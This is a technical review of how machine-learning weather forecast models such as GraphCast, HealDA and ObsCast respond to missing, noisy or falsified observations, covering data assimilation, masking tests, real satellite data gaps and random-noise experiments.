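# Robustness of machine-learning weather forecasts to missing, noisy and falsified observations

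## How observations become a forecast, and how they can fail

Machine-learning weather forecasting uses neural networks trained on records of past weather to predict the atmosphere. These networks, called learned forecast models, do the same job as numerical weather prediction (NWP), which since the mid-twentieth century has produced forecasts by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. Learned models now beat the best physics-based forecasts on many standard scores and need a small fraction of the computing power to run. Weather services use them daily. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that supplies global forecasts to national weather services, made its learned model AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

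A learned model gets all its information about today's weather from its input, which comes from instruments. Satellites break down, thermometers drift, and someone with access to the data could deliberately alter it. A model is robust if its forecasts get only slightly worse in these cases. The usual scores don't measure robustness because forecasters compute them from undamaged inputs.

### What the instruments contribute

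Every day ECMWF receives around 800 million observations and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Satellites observe the oceans, deserts and polar regions, where there are few weather stations, and a forecast for next week depends on conditions there.

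Satellites measure temperature indirectly, through radiances, the strength of the infrared or microwave radiation that reaches the instrument. Each gas absorbs and emits at its own wavelengths, so a set of radiances holds information about temperature and humidity at different heights, but a single radiance typically depends on a fairly deep layer of air, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* explains. Other instruments estimate wind by tracking clouds between images or bouncing radar off ripples on the sea. Radio occultation infers temperature and humidity from how much the atmosphere delays navigation-satellite signals.

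Stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply far less data than satellites, but they measure the air around them directly. Balloon-borne instruments (radiosondes) give accurate local profiles of the atmosphere. Weather centres also use these conventional measurements as a reference to detect and correct satellite biases. The Met Office (2025), Britain's national weather service, reports that satellites supply 90 to 95% of the observations its global system uses, but that conventional observations account for about 20% of the total impact on forecasts. On those figures, an average conventional observation has two to five times the impact of an average satellite one, so the number of lost or damaged values is a poor guide to how much the forecast will worsen.

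### From a radiance to an analysis

A polar-orbiting satellite might, for example, measure a microwave radiance over the South Pacific. The space agency that runs the satellite calibrates the reading and sends it out over a dedicated network, and it can reach ECMWF's system within hours. The reading then goes through quality control. *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting* (Schmidt, Akila and colleagues, 2026), a white paper written under contract to ECMWF, describes the usual checks. Software compares the value with the climatology, meaning the average for that place and time of year. Staff remove duplicates, correct for drifting sensors and block unreliable sources.

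The surviving radiance then enters data assimilation, which combines new measurements with a short earlier forecast, called the background. Software called an observation operator takes the background's estimate of temperature and humidity over that stretch of ocean and calculates the radiance the satellite should have measured if the estimate were right. Assimilation then adjusts the estimate to bring the calculated radiance closer to the measured one, while keeping it close to the background. The balance depends on how much error the centre assumes in the measurement and in the background. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), does this for millions of measurements spread over a window of time, while keeping the estimate consistent with physical laws. The result is the analysis, a gridded best estimate of the present atmosphere.

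Neighbouring measurements, the background and the physics thus partly counteract a wrong radiance. Schmidt and colleagues nevertheless cite operational experience that individual erroneous observations can significantly influence an NWP forecast, and they expect that an input far outside the training data may harm a learned model more.

Data assimilation is also slow. ECMWF produces a global analysis every six hours, and *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the newest one available is always between 6 and 12 hours old. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that assimilation uses roughly 40% of the computing in ECMWF's operational forecasting. The delay and the computing demands are the main reasons several groups now want to replace assimilation.

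### How a learned model steps forward

A numerical weather prediction (NWP) model calculates how the atmosphere will change using equations for motion, heat and moisture. Scientists improve it by refining the equations and the numerical methods. A learned model has millions of internal weights in place of these equations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions match what happened next in an archive of past weather.

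For most models that archive is ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. ECMWF made it by running a single 2016 version of its assimilation system over decades of past observations, so that software changes would not cause jumps in the record. ERA5 gives the state of the global atmosphere every hour on a grid of 0.25 degrees, about 28 kilometres at the equator. It uses observations in 12-hour windows, so an ERA5 state can draw on measurements made up to nine hours after its nominal time, which a live forecaster would not yet have.

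Google DeepMind's GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), for example, forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. Its input is two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier. Each state holds 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or some 236 million numbers. An encoder transfers them to a coarser mesh that covers the globe, 16 network layers pass information between points of the mesh, and a decoder turns the result into a change, which is added to the current state to give the forecast for six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, the program uses its output as the next input, a procedure known as rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and less than a minute on one machine-learning chip, while ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast, at finer resolution, took around an hour.

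From the third step onwards, both of GraphCast's input states are its own earlier output. Observations therefore affect the forecast only through the two starting states, and no later measurement corrects errors in them.

GraphCast was trained to minimise mean squared error. When several outcomes are possible, their average has the lowest expected error, so GraphCast's maps become blurrier the further ahead it forecasts. GenCast, from the same laboratory, avoids this by producing many distinct forecasts (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023). Each 12-hour step starts from random noise, which the network refines in stages into a plausible next state, given the two previous states. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, and the spread of a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, indicates how uncertain the outcome is. With 50 members, GenCast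 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

Ensembles also allow for error in the starting state. Price and colleagues added perturbations to ERA5 that reflect ECMWF's uncertainty about it, and the ensemble version of AIFS uses the varied starting states from ECMWF's physics-based system, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026). These variations account for errors of the expected kind and size. If a fault has shifted the analysis, every member starts near the wrong state, and the members' forecasts can be bad even when they closely match.

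In live operation, a model trained on ERA5 has to start from some other analysis, because even the preliminary version of ERA5 appears about five days late, as Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*. They started GraphCast, AIFS and two other models from the American weather service's analysis and generally found larger errors, measured against ERA5, than when the models started from ERA5. They do not conclude that the American analysis is worse, since its difference from the training data is enough to reduce skill.

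### Where measurements enter

GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS and two widely tested Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, all start from a conventional analysis. A measurement error must therefore get through quality control and assimilation before it can affect their forecasts. Dance, of the University of Reading, notes that physics-based and learned forecasts start from the same analysis. Agreement between them is thus weak evidence that the analysis was sound.

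Learned assimilation replaces the step before the forecast, which turns measurements into a gridded analysis. HealDA, a network from the chip maker NVIDIA and partners, does this in under a second, using 24 hours of measurements, on the order of ten million numbers. Existing learned models can start from its analysis without retraining. Gupta and colleagues found that these forecasts lose less than one day of useful range compared with forecasts started from ERA5. The gap comes mostly from the starting state. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard summary of large-scale weather, HealDA's analysis differs from ERA5 by about 5 metres, while ECMWF's operational analysis differs by about 2.5. HealDA takes no background forecast as input, so it doesn't compare each measurement with an independent forecast, as conventional assimilation does. It can still check instruments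 against each other if it learned to in training.

Seo and colleagues kept the background state and searched for the adjustment to it that makes a learned model's short forecast agree with observations. In one experiment, they placed artificial temperature readings at scattered points over the Tibetan Plateau and shifted them by up to 5 degrees either way. The analysis changed in proportion to the shift, including at nearby points with no reading, while the typical change outside the region stayed below about 0.08 degrees. Over the following ten days, the warm and cold cases drew closer together but kept opposite signs. The experiment covered only one date and one model, but it shows shifted readings changing both the analysis and the forecast that follows.

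Observation-driven models forecast directly from measurements, without a conventional analysis. ECMWF's *GraphDOP* (2024) takes in satellite and conventional observations and predicts future observations, with no reanalysis in training or use. ECMWF is developing it alongside its analysis-based models (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*). Gupta and colleagues judge that forecasts of this type have so far shown useful skill mainly at shorter range. Regional systems have progressed further. ObsCast, built for the United States and Europe, outperforms operational NWP on near-surface variables up to 18 hours ahead (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*). Along the northern edge of the United States, however, its errors rise well above those of the American high-resolution model at longer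 lead times, because it has no continuous information about the weather coming in from Canada.

WeatherNext 3, which Google runs operationally, already combines these designs. It takes two analysis states and the 12 latest hourly mosaics of geostationary satellite images. At 14:00 UTC, for example, its newest image dates from 13:00, while the latest available analysis dates from 06:00. A defect in the images can therefore reach the forecast within about an hour, without passing through assimilation.

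### Three kinds of fault

We define faults relative to the true value $y$ of a quantity at the place and time given in the data record. Let $\tilde y$ be the value that reaches the forecasting system.

A value is missing if no $\tilde y$ arrives in time for the forecast, so even an accurate reading counts as missing if it arrives a day late.

A value has an accidental error if it arrives, differs from $y$, and nobody chose the difference to mislead. Such a value is $\tilde y = y + b + r$, where the random part $r$ varies from reading to reading and averages out to zero, while the systematic part $b$, or bias, persists. Averaging a thousand readings with independent random errors reduces the typical random error by a factor of about 32, but doesn't reduce a bias that all the readings share.

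A falsified value is $\tilde y = y + \delta$, where a person or program chose $\delta$ to mislead. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) quote a similar description from the EU AI Act, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", although the Act does not regulate weather forecasting in particular. They add that nobody has observed such attacks on operational forecasting systems.

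A miscalibrated satellite that reads half a degree warm everywhere has a systematic error, which is dangerous because it affects a whole stream of data. Weather centres estimate such biases by comparing the satellite's readings with those from instruments that do not share the bias, which is why the few conventional measurements matter so much. If the calibration drifts, the centres have to update their estimate.

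A jammed signal is harder to classify. If a transmitter drowns out the navigation signals that radio occultation depends on, no value arrives, so the value is missing even though somebody acted on purpose. Intent still matters, because a jammer can choose which readings disappear, perhaps those upstream of a particular storm, and a test that removes readings at random does not represent that choice. If the receiver instead outputs garbled numbers that nobody chose, the error is accidental. If the transmitter sends a counterfeit signal built to produce a chosen reading, the value is falsified.

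Suppose someone moves a weather station with a working thermometer from a meadow to the edge of a car park. As long as the record gives the old site, the readings carry a systematic error, because $y$ refers to the recorded location. Schmidt and colleagues list wrong location data among the ordinary causes of faulty input. Correcting the record removes this error, although the car park may still represent the surrounding grid square poorly. If the person moved the station to raise temperature forecasts, the readings are false in the sense used here, even though each is correct for the station's actual location.

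One type of fault can also turn into another before the data reach the forecast model. A reading that quality control rejects becomes a missing value, even if it correctly measured an extreme event. Assimilation fills gaps in the measurements with information from the background and from neighbouring data, so a model such as GraphCast receives a complete grid that is less accurate in places. Lam and colleagues filled a few gaps themselves in the archive of ECMWF forecasts that they used for comparison. About one grid value in ten million was missing for one variable, and they replaced the missing values with a weighted average of their neighbours.

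An observation's value alone cannot show whether an error in it is accidental or deliberate, because either kind could shift the reading by the same half-degree. But accidental errors follow a statistical distribution that a forecasting centre can estimate from past data, whereas a falsifier can look for the combination of changes that does the most harm.

### Robustness and how to measure it

Robustness in this report means the loss of forecast quality as a function of the type and the size of the fault. To measure it one needs a score, and the usual one is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For one variable, such as temperature at a given height, and one lead time,

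$$R(\hat z, z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(\hat z_i - z_i)^2}$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the forecast at grid point $i$, $z_i$ the value that the analysis later gives for that point, $N$ the number of points, and $a_i$ a weight for the area of the grid cell, with an average of one.

The way RMSE is averaged over dates affects how much a rare failure raises a model's score. Lam and colleagues follow a common benchmark and take the square root for each forecast before averaging over dates. Many other studies average the squared errors over dates before taking the root. If 99 forecasts have an RMSE of 1 and one has an RMSE of 10, the first method gives 1.09 and the second gives 1.41, so a model that fails badly once in a hundred days looks much safer under the first.

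Write $f(x)$ for the forecast from a clean input $x$, and $E_0$ for its average error. Masking tests withhold part of the input and measure

$$E_{\text{mask}}(m) = \operatorname{mean}_x\, R\big(f(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot c),\, z\big)$$

Here $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which values stay, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $c$ contains the replacements for the withheld values, for example the climatology. The choice of $c$ can affect the result as much as the choice of $m$. Observation-driven models often don't need $c$, because they can accept a shorter list of measurements.

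Random-noise tests measure the expected error when the input carries random errors $n$ of typical size $\sigma$, usually stated relative to the normal variation of each variable:

$$E_{\text{noise}}(\sigma) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,n}\, R\big(f(x+n),\, z\big)$$

For falsified input the relevant number is the largest error that any change within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ can cause:

$$E_{\max}(\varepsilon) = \operatorname{mean}_x\, \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} R\big(f(x+\delta),\, z\big)$$

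Studies of attacks adapt both parts of this formula. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) replace $R$ with the attacker's aim, such as high wind speeds over London. They require the changes to each variable in the gridded analysis to average zero and have a standard deviation of at most $\varepsilon$. A computer search may miss the most harmful $\delta$, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

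In each case the robustness loss is the measured error minus $E_0$, and it should be reported together with $E_0$. A forecast that always repeats the climatology loses nothing when the instruments fail, because it never used them, but it is useless. A milder version of this problem affects real models. Gupta and colleagues argue that some common training methods lower both the error score and the growth of differences between forecasts by smoothing away fine detail, which makes the forecasts less physically realistic. Such a model can look robust because it no longer responds to things that matter. Conversely, Schmidt and colleagues stress that a system can score very well on clean inputs and still be unstable when conditions change.

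A forecast model should be somewhat sensitive to its starting state, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Gupta and colleagues estimate that forecast error roughly doubles every day on average. At that rate, a small error in the starting state becomes about 32 times larger in five days, even in a perfect model. The growth continues until the error is as large as ordinary differences in weather. Schmidt and colleagues therefore want models to be robust only to the extent that they can still reproduce unstable weather. A large response to a small input change is a defect only if the real atmosphere would have responded less.

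Performance in a changed climate is a separate problem from faulty observations, though many authors also call it robustness. The measurements are correct, but they may describe weather outside the range of the training archive, such as a record heatwave. Lam and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they trained versions of GraphCast on data up to different years and tested them all on 2021. The versions trained on more recent data generally did better. A change in the analysis system has a similar effect, even if the weather itself hasn't changed. When ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system in May 2026, Rasp and colleagues added several months of trial data from the new version to the training of WeatherNext 3. Retraining on recent data can help with both problems, but not with a forecast that starts from a broken sensor's readings.

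## Missing observations: masking tests and real outages

A neural network takes an input with a fixed layout, so if a weather station stops reporting, the network's designers have to choose what to put in its place. Models that start from an analysis, such as GraphCast, mostly avoid this choice because data assimilation has already filled the gaps. Tests on such models can also leave out missing data. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) replaced fields inside GraphCast and three other models with complete, error-free ones, and left realistic satellite coverage and missing data to later work.

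Forecasting systems that take in measurements directly have gaps in their input every hour. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that forecasting from observation streams alone would create new vulnerabilities to interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades in the observing network.

### What stands in for an absent value

*Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (Mena, Arenas and Dengel, 2024) describes four ways to handle missing sensors in models that combine several. Designers can fill in a fixed number, such as zero or the average from the training data. They can copy the values from a similar case in the training archive. They can train another network to reconstruct the missing readings from the available ones, for example an optical image from a radar image. Or they can build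 a separate model for each sensor and average the results from only the sensors that are available.

Two regional systems from Microsoft use the simplest technique, filling in a fixed number. One is ObsCast. The other is its predecessor, which Zhao, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *OMG-HD*, built for the continental United States. Both scale every variable to the range from −1 to 1 and put a zero wherever there is no reading. If the scaling is linear,

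$$x' = 2\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} - 1,$$

then zero stands for the middle of the variable's range. For temperatures between −50 and 50 °C, it stands for 0 °C. Suppose a station near Chicago reports 38 °C in a heatwave and then loses its connection. The number in its grid cell is now the same as for a reading of 0 °C, and nothing in that number distinguishes a broken connection from a sudden fall of 38 degrees.

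The network can sometimes tell from the other inputs whether a zero means a missing value. OMG-HD's grid has about 655,000 cells, and only about 3% of them contain stations. Each station supplies up to nine values. Nine exact zeros together hardly ever occur in real weather but are common in the training data, so the network can learn that they mean an empty cell. Fewer than 2,000 stations report pressure, so a zero for pressure alone usually means a missing value too. A missing temperature at an otherwise working station is harder to recognise, because the zero appears among real readings and could be one itself.

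HealDA, NVIDIA's learned assimilation system, groups its encoded readings by grid cell, satellite and channel, and averages each group. If a group is empty, the software writes zeros. It also adds a mask value to each group, which is 1 if at least one reading arrived and 0 if none did, so the network can learn to respond differently to a measured zero and a missing value. The mask stays at 1 even if a group loses nine of its ten readings, because it doesn't count them.

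Even with a mask, a network may do badly when it loses a sensor that was always present in training. Sensor dropout removes sensors at random during training so that the weights adjust to incomplete input. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for ObsCast's analysis model. In each training example, they hid the station whose reading the model had to reconstruct and removed other stations at random from the surrounding square of 25 by 25 cells.

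Training with sensor dropout can reduce accuracy when no data is missing. Mena and colleagues found this in three tasks related to weather forecasting: recognising crops, estimating the moisture of vegetation and estimating air pollution. With all sensors working, dropout lowered the crop score from 0.648 to 0.598, where 1 is perfect. The share of variation that the model explained fell from 0.714 to 0.655 for moisture and from 0.917 to 0.525 for pollution. They suspect that training concentrated on the incomplete cases. With three sensors, for example, seven combinations include at least one sensor, but only one includes all three.

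They scored robustness with

$$P = \min\left(1,\ \exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{missing}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{full}}}\right)\right),$$

which equals 1 if missing sensors do no harm. The score depends only on the ratio of the two errors, so a model that is poor from the start can do well on it. Averaging separate single-sensor models gave some of the best robustness scores, but on pollution this method explained only 0.308 of the variation with every sensor working.

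### Removing weather stations at random

In the OMG-HD test, Zhao and colleagues withheld a random 5, 15, 30 or 50% of the stations at forecast time. They did not retrain the model, and they left its satellite and radar data intact. The forecasts covered the first three days of each month of 2023, up to 12 hours ahead. They compared these forecasts with those from the American weather service's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model with a 3-kilometre grid.

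With all stations present, OMG-HD's average error was lower than HRRR's by 13% for temperature, 17% for wind speed, 48% for humidity and 32% for surface pressure. The error grew slightly with each further cut in stations, but for humidity and surface pressure it stayed below HRRR's throughout. For temperature and wind speed, where OMG-HD's lead had been smallest, it stayed below HRRR's except in hours 1 to 2 and 9 to 12.

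Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on ObsCast, withholding 30% and 50% of stations and forecasting up to 18 hours ahead. Errors were nearly the same as with full input when 30% of stations were missing, and modestly higher when 50% were. Both papers plot these results as curves and don't give percentages.

According to the ObsCast paper, even the 50% loss stays well within the system's lead over HRRR. That lead depends on what the forecasts are scored against, and this test used ObsCast's own analysis. Scored against station readings, ObsCast's temperature forecasts are slightly worse than HRRR's beyond 14 hours even when every station reports. The choice of reference can matter a great deal. When Gupta and colleagues scored several systems' humidity forecasts against HealDA's analysis, which is smoother than ERA5, every system appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of useful range.

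Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSSM*, tested a different kind of model, which forecasts for individual stations and uses no satellite data or grid. Its input is the last 48 hours of temperature, dew point, wind and pressure at a station, plus the station's records from earlier years for the same calendar dates, including those being forecast. In tests using data from more than 5,000 stations worldwide, they removed 20, 40 or 80% of the recent values at random. They compared TSSM with WSSM, a station model that does not use earlier years, and with WSSM combined with Merlin, a method for making forecasts more tolerant of missing data. The table gives the mean absolute error of temperature forecasts over five days, in degrees Celsius.

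| Recent values removed | TSSM | WSSM | WSSM with Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54 | 2.97 | not given |
| 20% | 2.63 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| 40% | 2.64 | 5.22 | 4.59 |
| 80% | 2.64 | 8.42 | 5.94 |

With 80% of the values missing, TSSM's error rose by 4%, while WSSM's nearly tripled. TSSM's accuracy fell more on rare events. The share of the most extreme wind speeds it forecast correctly fell from 9.6% with complete data to 6.9%, and the share for the most extreme dew points fell from 16.4% to 11.8%.

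Oddly, TSSM's temperature error hardly changes whether 20% or 80% of the readings are removed. One possible reason is that removing 80% at random still leaves about ten of the 48 hourly readings, scattered over two days, and temperature usually changes slowly enough for ten readings to show most of its course. Another is that TSSM relies mainly on the earlier years, which Yang and colleagues left complete. Removing all 48 hours would help distinguish these explanations. If the error stayed near 2.6 degrees, the forecast would be little more than a refined climatology. ECMWF's physics-based forecast had an error of 1.99 degrees at the same range, so TSSM is less accurate despite its stability.

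### Why random removal is a mild test

Neighbouring stations measure much the same air, and satellites and radar observe the same weather. Much of a station's information is therefore available elsewhere, as ObsCast's results show. Zhao and colleagues withheld about 800 American stations from the system, using them neither as input nor as training targets. At these stations, ObsCast's temperature analysis still had a 5.9% lower error than the American weather service's surface analysis, compared with 11.2% lower at the stations used in training. If half the stations disappear at random, most places in a dense network still have a working station nearby.

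Real failures often remove neighbouring stations together. A storm can cut the power to every station in the area, and a communications fault in one country can stop data arriving from its whole network. In the OMG-HD paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real situations are far more complex than random masking.

The difference can be large. Suppose, for example, that a country has 20,000 stations spread evenly over 1,000 districts. Each reading differs from its district's average temperature by a random error of typically 1 degree, so the average of a district's 20 stations has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22 degrees. If a district has no stations left, forecasters must rely on other information, with a typical error of 3 degrees.

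| Loss | Share of stations lost | Error in the storm's district | National RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Half of each district's stations, at random | 50% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Every station in the storm's district | 0.1% | 3.00 | 0.24 |

The national RMSE is much higher under the random loss, but in the district where people need the forecast most, the error is over nine times larger when the local stations fail together. A random test would almost never include this case, because randomly removing half of all stations has about a one-in-a-million chance of removing all 20 in a given district. The ObsCast paper concludes that the system "does not depend excessively on any particular subset of surface stations". Random removal can't establish that, because every random half includes stations from nearly all parts of the country.

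With satellites, the timing of missing readings also matters. Suppose two satellites each pass over a stretch of ocean every 12 hours, six hours apart. Randomly deleting half of each satellite's readings still leaves new readings every six hours. Losing one satellite removes the same number of readings but leaves 12-hour gaps. If forecast error doubles every day, it grows by 19% in six hours and 41% in 12 hours.

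Some readings also matter far more than others for a particular forecast. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated how strongly each satellite humidity reading affected a forecast from a reduced version of GraphDOP, ECMWF's observation-driven model. The forecast was of surface pressure in Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the former Hurricane Martin arrived. For the one-day forecast, the most influential readings were slightly west of Ireland, where the storm was. For forecasts two and three days ahead, they were further west, around the low-pressure systems over the Atlantic. Random removal would leave many of these readings in place, but a single missed satellite pass could remove most of them.

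ObsCast's errors near the Canadian border suggest that losing a country's network would matter most downwind. The ObsCast and OMG-HD tests took place in a country with an unusually dense network. In the collection that Yang and colleagues used, Africa has 331 stations and South America 123. If half of these stopped reporting, many places would have no other station nearby.

### Losing a whole type of data

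Weather centres run observing system experiments, also called data-denial experiments, to find out what an instrument contributes. They withhold one type of data, such as all microwave radiances, over a long period, repeat the assimilation and the forecasts, and compare the results with a run that used all the data. The comparison shows how well the remaining instruments can make up for the loss.

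A cheaper method, forecast sensitivity-based observation impact, estimates each observation's contribution without removing anything. Let $x_b$ be the background, $x_a$ the analysis, $\mathcal M$ the forecast model and $x^{\text{ref}}$ the state against which the forecast is checked. The forecast error $e$ is a weighted sum of squared differences from $x^{\text{ref}}$, with the weights in a matrix $C$. The change in error due to the observations is then approximately

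$$e(x_a)-e(x_b) \approx (x_a-x_b)^T\Big[M_b^T C\big(\mathcal M(x_b)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)+M_a^T C\big(\mathcal M(x_a)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

The matrices $M_b^T$ and $M_a^T$ trace errors in the forecast back to the starting state, and the total can then be divided among the observations. Scientists have to write special code for this tracing in a physics-based model, but standard machine-learning software already does it for a neural network, which allowed Laloyaux and colleagues to apply the method to GraphDOP. They found that GraphDOP combines information from satellites and conventional instruments in its internal representation of the atmosphere.

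These contributions do not measure how much an outage would degrade the forecast, because the method calculates them with every other instrument present. If two satellites make the same measurement, for example, each gets about half the credit. Losing one might degrade the forecast only slightly, while losing both could degrade it by far more than the sum of their contributions.

In a data-denial test, Gupta and colleagues removed all "Level 2" products, which are quantities derived from raw measurements, from HealDA's input. These included satellite-derived winds and the temperature and humidity values supplied with the radio occultation data. HealDA's analysis error rose by 10 to 20% for most fields. It rose most for winds near the surface, which satellite radar normally constrains over the ocean.

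They then trained HealDA further without these products, for about a tenth of the original training time, and the penalty shrank to between 3 and 6%. Forecasts started from the retrained model's analysis lost about 3 to 6 hours of useful range compared with the original. Much of the initial penalty therefore came from the sudden change in the input, and the remaining data could make up for most of the lost information. A centre would face the larger penalty in a sudden failure, but it could retrain before a planned retirement and face only the smaller one. The original training took 8.3 days on eight chips, so a centre with the same hardware could retrain for a lasting outage in less than a day.

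Gupta and colleagues ran this test because they had found a problem in HealDA's input. The temperature and humidity values supplied with the radio occultation data came from the background forecast in the American weather service's assimilation system, interpolated to the occultation locations, rather than from measurements. The original HealDA therefore received some background information, even though it did not take a background field as input.

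### Real gaps in satellite data

HealDA's test year, 2022, also contained unplanned gaps. The archive of past observations lacked some data from microwave sounders, the satellite instruments that measure temperature and humidity at different heights, so HealDA had to produce its analyses without those readings. Some gaps were short, and others lasted for weeks or months. Gupta and colleagues think that the short gaps may be natural, but that the month-long ones may come from mistakes in publishing the archive.

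During the gaps, the RMSE of the analysis, measured against ERA5, rose by about 5 to 10% for most fields. It temporarily rose more for humidity about three kilometres up and for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface. Several of these larger rises coincided with long gaps in data from two sounders, MHS and ATMS, for instance in May 2022. Both instruments measure humidity, so larger humidity errors are expected. HealDA has to infer the height of the pressure surface from temperatures and winds, which makes its estimate of that height especially sensitive to missing data.

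If forecast error doubles every day, a starting error that is 5 to 10% larger shortens the forecast's useful range by about 2 to 3 hours. The actual loss may be somewhat larger, because in the Level 2 test an increase of 3 to 6% in the analysis error came with a loss of 3 to 6 hours.

These gaps are a harder test than random masking, because whole instruments were absent for weeks. But the comparison is between different dates, so changes in the weather may account for part of the difference. The losses also add to an error that was already larger than that of ECMWF's analysis.

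Gupta and colleagues attribute the modest losses to the zeros and the mask. HealDA's training may have helped too. It covered 2000 to 2021, when satellites entered and left service and ATMS replaced an older sounder, so the network had already learned to work with many sets of instruments. The background values in the occultation data may also have reduced the losses, since the version of HealDA in this test still received them.

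### The background as a memory

In conventional assimilation, the background carries information forward from earlier measurements. If a satellite fails at noon, its morning readings still influence the evening analysis through the forecast that started from them. HealDA uses only a 24-hour window of measurements, so Gupta and colleagues expect long outages to affect it more than they would a conventional system.

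A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose equally accurate measurements of a region arrive continuously, with independent errors, and forecast error doubles every day. After $t$ days, the squared error of an old measurement has grown by a factor of $4^t$, so the measurement is worth only $4^{-t}$ as much as a new one. If all measurements stopped $a$ days ago and the system uses those up to $b$ days old, the typical error of its estimate is proportional to

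$$E(a,b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4^{-a}-4^{-b}}}.$$

The value of $b$ is effectively infinite with a background and 1 with a 24-hour window. The table gives the error relative to a system with a background and no gap.

| Time since the last measurement | With a background | With a 24-hour window only |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 12 hours | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 18 hours | 1.68 | 3.11 |
| 24 hours | 2.00 | no measurements left |

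When data arrive normally, adding a background to the 24-hour window reduces the error by only about 13%. In early experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that a background improved HealDA's analysis by about 10%, even after substantial tuning, and they left it out because the gain did not justify the added complexity. But gaps are rare, so the gain during gaps could be much larger than the overall 10%.

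The calculation assumes that every instrument over the region stops at once. In the 2022 gaps HealDA still had other data, which helps to explain why it lost only 5 to 10%. Those results are good evidence that it can cope without some of its microwave sounders. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform if a region lost all its measurements for more than a day, because it would then have to rely on readings from elsewhere and on what it learned in training.

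After a month without an instrument, hardly anything remains of its last readings in any system, even one that uses a background. The background still helps because it holds several days of measurements from the working instruments, and the forecast moves that information with the weather. For example, a balloon launched over North America two days ago can improve today's analysis of the Atlantic, even though its readings have already dropped out of HealDA's window.

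This matters most where measurements are scarce. Gupta and colleagues report that the developers of FuXi Weather, a Chinese system that also works from raw observations, found a short-range background crucial for keeping assimilation stable when observations were sparse. Even so, FuXi Weather's error for the 500-hectopascal surface is about 70% larger than HealDA's, although the two groups used different grids and test years. A background also preserves mistakes. If a wrong reading gets through quality control and shifts the analysis, the next background starts from the shifted state, and later measurements have to correct it.

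## Random noise and corrupted starting states

Measurements that arrive can still be wrong. In random-noise tests, researchers estimate how much accidental errors matter by comparing forecasts from noisy and clean starting states. The results depend heavily on how they choose the random numbers.

### How a random-noise test works

Weather variables have different units, so testers scale the noise to each variable's standard deviation. In a test of FourCastNetv2, a learned model from NVIDIA, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, changed the value $x_L$ of each variable at each grid point $L$ to

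$$\tilde x_L = x_L + \xi_L,\qquad \xi_L \sim \mathcal N\big(\pm\alpha\mu_x,\ (\beta\sigma_x)^2\big)$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the variable's mean and standard deviation, $\beta$ sets the size of the random part, and $\alpha$ sets a bias that all points share. These changes apply to all 73 of the model's variables, including wind, temperature and humidity at 13 heights. Surface temperature has a standard deviation of roughly 20 °C globally, mostly because the tropics are much warmer than the poles, so noise with $\beta$ = 10% means typical temperature errors of about 2 °C.

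They drew a separate random number for every grid point. A neural network can easily learn to average away independent errors, but not errors that neighbouring points share. For a grid with 28-kilometre spacing, the table shows the typical error left after averaging over a square, as a share of the error at a single point. It compares independent errors with errors that are identical within each block of 10 by 10 points.

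| Width of the square | Independent errors | Same error within each block |
|---|---|---|
| 28 km | 100% | 100% |
| 280 km | 10% | 100% |
| 560 km | 5% | 50% |
| 1,120 km | 2.5% | 25% |

On the scale of a large storm, the correlated noise is ten times as strong as independent noise of the same nominal size. Errors in a real analysis are correlated because data assimilation uses each measurement to adjust the area around it. Selz and Craig (2023) found that ECMWF's estimate of the error in its wind analysis peaks at a scale of about 500 kilometres.

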